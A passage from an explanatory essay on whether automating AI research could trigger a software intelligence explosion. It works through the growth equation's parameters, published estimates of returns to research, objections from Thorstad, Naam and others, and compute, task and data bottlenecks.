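A lambda of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because most economists expect researchers to duplicate some work, which would put lambda below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Solomonoff suggested that one large machine might achieve more than separate researchers of the same total size, because its parts could share everything they knew. That might apply to digital researchers, but the estimates come from human researchers, who share ideas slowly.

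Repeating the calculation with a lambda of 0.5 and a beta of 0.36 shows how much this matters. These values are an illustration, not an estimate, and Chan and colleagues do not work through this case. r is still 1.39, but lambda minus beta is now only 0.14, so each doubling takes about 91% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up needs about 24 doublings, which take 44 months.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.36 |
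|---|---|---|
| r (λ/β) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| p (1 + λ − β) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 76% as long | 91% as long |
| Time until growth is ten times as fast | 17 months | 44 months |
| Rise in software quality by then | about 370-fold | about 14-million-fold |
| Time until the equation reaches infinity | 19 months | 49 months |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Two laboratories with the same r can differ greatly in how long they take to reach the tenfold speed-up, and even more in how much their software must improve to get there. If software can get at most a million times better, the first laboratory still achieves the speed-up, but the second never does.

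Papers define r differently, so readers need to check which meaning is intended. Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the power in the growth law, which is p here. Both quantities equal 1 at the threshold, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. In the table's first column they also match to two decimal places, because β is close to 1. In the second column λ/β is 1.39 and p is 1.14, so using 1.39 in a formula meant for p would predict far too fast an explosion.

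The 17-month figure follows from the equation and is not a forecast. The starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling comes from a period when companies were adding hardware and staff. A laboratory that suddenly had millions of digital researchers might start much faster, while one with a fixed stock of computers might start more slowly. The calculation also assumes that lambda and beta stay the same and that a better model starts work immediately, although training one takes time. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year. The laboratory in the example starts out improving its software more than sixfold a year.

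### Does each generation have to improve by as much as the last?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. It concerns change from one generation to the next, whereas r concerns change over time, so it is not equivalent to r = 1, despite the resemblance. Chalmers combines generations and time in an example where each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and thinks twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If every generation took two years, the same 10% gains would produce only exponential growth.

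Chalmers's conclusion also requires only that AI far beyond human level follow within decades, which could happen without an r above 1. Suppose lambda is 0.5 and beta is 1, so that r is 0.5 and progress slows after full automation. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, a hundredfold improvement takes about eight years. With r at 1 it takes two and a half years, and with Chan and colleagues' values about 16 months. Nobody knows whether software a hundred times as efficient would amount to AI far beyond any human, but software could still improve a great deal within decades even if progress slows.

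The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a different objection, that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his own argument rules this out by assuming that every generation gains at least some fixed minimum amount. The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show whether real AI systems would satisfy the assumption. No value of r captures McDermott's objection either. In the power-law equation, improvements may take longer and longer to find but never run out, so any limit has to come from something the equation leaves out.

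The philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence from computing to argue against the thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. The summary also cites findings that exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

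This is good evidence that spending more computation on one mind brings diminishing returns. If research labour rose only with the logarithm of A, the growth rate would eventually fall for any beta above zero, and automated research could not keep accelerating. But a laboratory can also use more efficient software to run more copies. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Thorstad's evidence therefore counts much more against a rapid rise in each mind's intelligence than against an acceleration driven by the number of minds. It also counts against the second if many ordinary researchers can't replace a few excellent ones.

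### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated self-improvement as a form of investment. An AI system can spend its mental work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which increase the mental work it can do next. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and he thought the dispute over an intelligence explosion was essentially about how large they are.

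He illustrated the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they stopped the reaction after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

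The resemblance between k and r is misleading. A reaction grows exponentially at a constant rate when k is above 1, but an automated laboratory's software already improves that way when r is exactly 1. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out, whereas a laboratory with an r below 1 keeps improving its software, only more and more slowly.

Yudkowsky's three scenarios correspond only roughly to r below, at and above 1. In the first, an "intelligence fizzle", the gain from mental work grows only as the logarithm of the work. Work of 1,000 units gives a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total gain only to 6.915. This is more pessimistic than an r below 1, because further rounds add almost nothing. In the second, "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and the economy settles into faster exponential growth, much as it would with r close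 to 1. In the third, an intelligence explosion, an AI system gets large returns and can reinvest them quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky argued for an explosion using evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If later gains in intelligence had been exponentially harder to find, it should have taken much longer. In the growth equation, this suggests a low beta. But natural selection works by trying small changes to genes, and improvements that are easy to find that way may be hard for an engineer to find. Yudkowsky himself called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

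The case for combustion rests on decades of roughly exponential economic growth. That growth doesn't establish that r is close to 1, because the number of researchers was growing too. With enough new researchers every year, technology can grow exponentially even if r is well below 1. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns precisely enough for historical evidence to count against them. The growth equation makes this possible, since anyone who predicts acceleration has to defend a lambda greater than beta.

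## Whether improvements get harder to find too quickly

The usual method of estimating r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared how fast research effort grew in various industries with how fast the technology improved. When a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r is the number of times the technology doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled.

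The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21.5 times in all. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive over the same period. The industry therefore needed eighteen times as much research, or about 4.2 doublings, to keep up the pace. Dividing the 21.5 doublings in transistors by the 4.2 doublings in research gives an r of about 5.

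Thorstad uses this case to show that good ideas become harder to find, and in chips they clearly did. But an r of 5 is far above 1, the threshold for acceleration. While research became eighteen times less productive, chips came to hold about three million times as many transistors. If the chips had done the research themselves, and the amount of research had risen in proportion to the transistors, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. So r can be above 1 even in a field where ideas are getting much harder to find.

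For the American economy as a whole, r seems to be well below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, and reports 0.25 from its own attempt to reproduce the result. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%.

### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI had its best data for Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test each proposed change to see whether it makes the program play better. Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure research effort, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data also fit values slightly above 1.

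For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only the average rate of improvement over several years. It measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each field. It then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it using the data, in this case a single average for each field.

| Field | What the software does | Central estimate of r |
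|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Plays chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Finds the best plan under simple numerical constraints | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Recognises images | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.5 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used these results to estimate r for AI research in general. They considered computer vision the most relevant of the five, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then made two adjustments based on judgement. They raised the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4 because it leaves out several kinds of progress, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the laboratory's stock of computers would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

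A range of 0.5 to 2 for r allows very different outcomes. Suppose that lambda is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes a month, as Eth and Davidson assume in their examples. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and software becomes about 13 times as good in the first year. If r is 2, software quality in the equation reaches infinity in less than three and a half months.

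In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added one for language models. They measured research effort by counting each field's papers in a database of academic publications. They measured progress using existing estimates of how fast each field's software had become more efficient, and assumed a constant rate. Their method was again Bayesian.

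The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals of 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning, and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models.

When an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown, but the two aren't necessarily equally likely. If the probability in the first interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of it lies above 1. With no other evidence, a reader could reasonably bet on acceleration in that field but couldn't rule out slowdown.

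The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but only just. It is also valid only if the growth equation is right and the number of papers is a good measure of research effort. The estimates for the other two fields depend on the same assumptions, so one mistake could make all three too high. The three results above 1 are therefore weaker evidence than three results from independent methods would be.

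### A lambda above 1

The average lambda in these estimates is 1.40, but Ord notes that the standard theory caps lambda at 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to estimate lambda and beta separately, but hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

The strange value of lambda doesn't by itself discredit the estimates of r, because data on steady growth can determine only the ratio of lambda to beta. A lambda of 1.40 with a beta of 1.01 fits the same steady growth as a lambda of 1 with a beta of 0.72.

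Lambda affects how sharply progress would accelerate. With a lambda of 1.40, Chan and colleagues' fully automated laboratory takes about 17 months to reach ten times today's rate of progress. If lambda is 1 and r stays the same, it takes about 23 months. In that case, software would also have to become about 3,900 times better by then, instead of about 370 times, so the laboratory would be more likely to hit some limit first.

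### Why the true value might be lower

Computing power grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra computers. Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this in a second estimate, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model training became about three times as efficient each year.

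If all of that progress is attributed to the staff, r is about 1.3, but it falls to just under 1 if computing power also counts as a research input. The second figure gives computing two thirds of the weight because that is roughly its share of research spending.

Even the lower figure assumes that the supply of digital researchers and the stock of computers both keep growing. If only the supply of researchers grows, Ho and Whitfill's formula cuts every estimate of r to a third, which lowers their highest from 1.9 to about 0.6. The cut depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting answers to that question from two versions of its model.

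Some software improvements also help more on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It saves a great deal of computation in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. They cite *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, a November 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

This can make software seem to improve when nobody has had a new idea. For example, a design might halve the computation needed to train a small model but cut it to a twentieth for a large one. As companies buy more computers and train larger models, the measured benefit of the design rises from twofold to twentyfold. A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would get no such increase.

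Eth and Davidson add that each increase in computing power may have given researchers new, easy improvements to find. Nobody had looked for algorithms that worked at that scale, because nobody could have run them. If hardware stayed fixed, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already found the easiest improvements.

### Why it might be higher

Most estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. They leave out later improvements, such as further training on particular skills, better prompts, and software that lets the model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often improved a model's performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. But each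 technique gives its gain only once, so such techniques raise r in the long run only if researchers keep finding new ones.

Counting papers or authors can make r too high or too low if the researchers it misses increase at a different rate from those it includes. A count of papers about language, for example, misses researchers in computer vision, even though language models commonly use an idea that came largely from that field: "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a neural network. Missing the same share of researchers every year does not affect r, since a count that always misses half of them still shows the same number of doublings.

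AI companies also use ideas from universities, where Ho and Whitfill think staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. If so, including universities would lower the estimated growth in research effort for the same progress, which would raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill add that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models.

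Another limitation is that the estimates for vision and language measure the computation needed to train a model. The argument depends on how many digital researchers a laboratory can run, which is limited by the computation needed to use a trained model. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

The growth in computing power seems the most serious of these problems, since allowing for it alone lowers the estimate based on OpenAI from above 1 to below 1. But no one has measured the other errors well enough to say whether they would cancel this one out.

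### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond ours. He considers that an extraordinary claim and says its defenders must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and readily take the bait, but the remaining fish are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Digital researchers would face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Thorstad argues that even a small decline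 in research productivity would grow very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

But the number of digital researchers compounds too. Suppose lambda is 1 and software quality doubles ten times, so the same computers can run about a thousand times as many researchers. If r is 1.4, further progress becomes about 140 times as hard, and the larger workforce more than makes up for it. If r is 0.7, progress becomes about 20,000 times as hard, and the workforce is far too small to compensate. A commenter on a forum summary of the paper, then a Global Priorities Institute working paper, made the general point that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of improving intelligence. Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming show that difficulty rises, but the technology in those fields did not supply its own researchers.

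His argument is stronger when he asks how long acceleration would last. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and some models suggest that for much of the century it grew faster than exponentially. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if this pattern continued, the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion. Similarly, an r above 1 in past data doesn't show that r will stay above 1 while software becomes thousands of times better.

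Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is research effort adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. He supports this with past progress in hardware and software, which he takes to mean that the intelligence of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months. In the model, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

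Thorstad replies that hardware improved at roughly that rate but intelligence did not. Moreover, steady doubling implies such a steep fall in recalcitrance only if research effort stays constant, but in semiconductors it rose eighteenfold. The effort needed to add one more transistor still fell enormously, but each doubling took more effort than the last.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

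Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues as evidence that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The study covered chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

As Ord's chess example showed, however, whether an improvement looks linear depends on the unit of measurement. The formula behind Elo ratings is

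odds of winning = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

so a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. The table shows a program that gains 50 points a year, playing against an opponent that started out equally strong and never improves. The expected score counts a draw as half a win.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
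| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

By the end, the expected score has almost stopped rising, even though the odds are still growing tenfold every eight years. All three columns are correct, so "linear gains" in chess are not necessarily small or slow.

Percentage growth in Elo points is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Komodo's rating is about 17% higher, but adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change that percentage without changing the result of any game. The 476-point difference is meaningful because it implies an expected score of 94% for Komodo in one game and, ignoring draws, about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

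The choice of scale also affects estimates of r. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.83 for chess measures progress by equivalent computing time. If, hypothetically, the odds of winning rose with the square of computing time, the same data would give an r of 1.66 for the odds. If they rose with its square root, r would be 0.42. The threshold of 1 therefore separates acceleration from slowdown only if doubling the measured quantity also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do.

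This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Choosing a different scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, so the rising odds in chess are not evidence of an intelligence explosion. Both sides need a measure that tracks useful research. The efficiency of running a fixed model comes close, because the number of digital researchers rises in proportion to it. There is no comparable rule for how much more research a more intelligent model can do.

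Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs to do them. Chan and colleagues report that METR's estimate of this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Hours of expert work are closer to research output than Elo points are. But a system that can complete a task twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice as much research, and the computing power behind these systems was growing exponentially too.

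### Could each new mind be harder to design than the last?

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing minds might rise faster than the minds' abilities. In posts that Gwern quotes, Naam pointed out that many problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In computational chemistry, for example, even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computation for a system twice the size. If designing a mind is like this, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

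The 70% figure seems to come from dividing √2 by 2, and it doesn't fit his own example. In that example, a team with an intelligence of 1 has built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI with twice the team's ability should get √2 times as far as the team did, so its successor would have an intelligence of 2.83, which is higher than the AI's 2.

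Naam's broader conclusion still follows from this corrected version. The next successors reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series approaches 4 without passing it. In a follow-up post, he reported that progress levelled off under almost any assumption in which difficulty rose faster than intelligence.

Gwern objects that an AI could always produce a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by copying itself. He also points out that Naam's model gives every generation the same amount of computation. If a system can use more computers or spend longer on the problem, the series does not have to stop at 4.

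The result also changes if each generation can build on the last one's work. Suppose the total research needed to reach a given level of intelligence is proportional to the square of that level, and a mind's yearly research is proportional to its intelligence. Doubling the total research then gives half a doubling of intelligence, so r is 0.5, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Naam's objection therefore amounts to claiming that r is below 1.

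That depends on how much more research a more intelligent mind can do. If a mind twice as intelligent does more than four times as much, progress accelerates even though difficulty still rises with the square. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little evidence on this. They think the returns to greater intelligence in research might be extremely high, which would raise r, but that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

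Naam thought the difficulty might even rise exponentially, as it does for finding the exact shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). In that case progress would slow drastically. Gwern replies that such results usually concern perfect answers to the hardest cases, and that good approximations can take far less computation. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Similarly, an AI laboratory can make progress with a design that is imperfect but better than its last one.

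## Work that extra copies and speed do not shorten

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments. A digital researcher that thinks 1,000 times faster does the thinking in about two hours, but still has to wait 10 days. The whole project goes only about 9.9 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

If waiting for experiments takes up 10% of a research project, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project no more than 10 times faster. A researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster would finish about 91 times faster if waiting took up 1% of the project, and not quite twice as fast if it took up half. Extra copies don't shorten the wait either, because a thousand researchers wait just as long for an experiment as one does.

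This calculation assumes that the faster researcher runs the same experiments as before. But in 43 minutes it could do what feels like a month of thinking about which experiments to run, and conclude that half of them are unnecessary. If that cut the waiting to five days, the project would go almost 20 times faster. So the speed-up depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

### How far one input can stand in for another

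Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how strongly buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can raise output without limit even if the other stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and output cannot rise past a limit set by the fixed input.

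The usual formula for the speed of progress, with research labour L and computing C, is

speed = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Setting ρ (rho) to −1, which makes the elasticity 0.5, and the weights to 0.1 for waiting and 0.9 for thinking gives the 100-day project. The table shows what happens when labour grows while computing stays fixed, with both inputs starting at 1 and weighted equally.

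| σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | no limit |

A ceiling on speed is a serious problem for the intelligence-explosion argument. Near the ceiling, more researchers barely speed up progress, while improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Epoch AI raised this objection using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this would limit AI software to about six times its present rate of progress. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present rate.

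### Computing for experiments

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the rental price of computing power and the amount used for research. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they could estimate how strongly the companies switched towards it.

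In one version of the model, research uses labour and raw computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, so when the price of computing halves relative to wages, a laboratory uses about six times as much computing per employee. On this estimate, the two inputs are strong substitutes, and a shortage of computing would not stop an intelligence explosion.

In the other version of the model, research needs both labour and experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as buyers do when they can't easily replace the more expensive input. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate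 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under the familiar condition that lambda is greater than beta. If it is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if beta is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative beta fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

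Neither estimate is very reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, the 2.58 falls to 0.89, which crosses the threshold and changes the conclusion, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate for large experiments stays near or below zero in every check, but Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they made the crude assumption that it was a third of training computing for every company in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

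The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define experiments differently. An error in the fraction would not matter if the fraction stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies seems to know whether it did.

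### Large experiments or small ones

Forethought argues that better algorithms relieve the shortage by reducing the computation each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train the same model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on the same computers. One objection is that better algorithms also make the company's largest models more capable, so an experiment at the scale of those models needs as much computation as before. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of large experiments doesn't rise when algorithms improve.

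Forethought answers that the world's capacity for large experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7 or 0.8, since the growing number of researchers could have partly made up for the missing experiments.

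Large experiments also appear to matter. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale need the most computing to find and validate. A researcher who tested the transformer only on small models, where it saves relatively little computing, could easily have underestimated it.

Digital researchers might get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single such improvement would raise the limit on useful experiments without removing it, but if the researchers kept getting better at prediction, the limit would keep rising.

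Forethought also points out that economic estimates measure the effect of adding more workers, not better ones. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best instead of average. Its own best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, partly because AI researchers can think of many ways to use abundant labour, such as stopping unpromising experiments early. It therefore expects limited computing to matter little until research labour has grown by a factor of around 100,000. That is debatable, because the table above shows a threefold difference in speed between −0.2 and 0 when labour has grown only a thousandfold. After allowing for the shortage of computing, Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%.

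A randomised experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, with AI agents in place of human researchers to save money. Suppose some teams got ten times as many equally good agents but no extra computing. With equal weights on labour and computing, they would progress 4.6 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution were 2.58, and no faster if it were zero. The experiment would also need to include very large numbers of agents, because an elasticity measured at ten times the labour might not hold at a million times.

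In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose a second test of how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. The results would help decide which version of Whitfill and Wu's model is closer to the truth. Only a few companies have enough computers to run this test at the largest scale. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, although their answers would only be guesses.

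### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

People, as well as computers, can limit how fast research goes. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, models research as many tasks, only some of which AI can do. In his model, AI progress raises both "capability", the share of tasks AI can do, and "efficiency", the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

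If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, so they are complements. However much AI labour there is, research output then can't exceed

output of humans alone ÷ (share of tasks that only humans can do)^2.56

The limit is about six times what humans would achieve alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them.

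If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A fixed research workforce can't keep up as improvements get harder to find, so an explosion needs both capability and efficiency to rise fast enough.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which, like r, has to be above 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour. In logarithmic units, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research labour by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), so the return is 1.07.

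The capability return takes more steps, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of tasks instead:

1. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth. The rest came from extra computing, which a software explosion would have to do without.
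3. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do.
4. Together, these figures imply that the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year.
5. Adjusting for the elasticity between tasks and dividing by the growth of research labour gives a return of 3.45.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that 96 tasks chosen to test AI systems have the same mix of lengths as real AI research, and that length is what makes a task hard for AI. A researcher may need only a few minutes to choose between two projects, but that choice may still be hard to automate.

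To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability rose fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% the reverse happened. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor to support one.

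The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly efficiency is improving. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Only one of the four estimates behind Tadepalli's figure measures the computation needed to run a model, and that estimate's 90% interval is from 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold a year.

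The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will have far better research judgement than any human, which could make an explosion more likely. Because the model assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, it doesn't apply to a laboratory that has automated everything.

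Uneven automation could also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and think they are likely, since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

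### Training data

A million digital researchers would still need data to train the next model. In some fields, AI can generate its own. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful attempts. This works well in mathematics, where software can check a proof, and in programming, where a computer can run and test the code.

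Much of AI research is like this too. A computer can easily measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but a convincing test of a new design for the whole model may require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to contribute more to reducing running costs than to redesigning whole models. Other questions, such as whether a research programme was worth pursuing or a company's strategy was sound, take years to answer or depend on human judgement. There is no quick automatic way to check the answers, and a model that trains only on what is easy to check may not get much better at such questions.

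AI progress could therefore accelerate unevenly. AI might get better and better at improving algorithms, because the feedback loop needs only the skills used in that work, while improving much more slowly at most other jobs for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such an acceleration could sustain itself without a similar one in the economy. It would still affect mathematics and software, and some of the new abilities might eventually carry over to other work.

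Researchers disagree about how serious the shortage of data is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would mean that better algorithms solve the problem by themselves. But some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data, and Ho and Whitfill say that if most of it does, a software intelligence explosion is less likely. Researchers could test this by training models with new algorithms on old data, and with old algorithms on new data, and comparing the gains. There are hardly any public figures even for how much AI companies spend on data.

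### More and better chips

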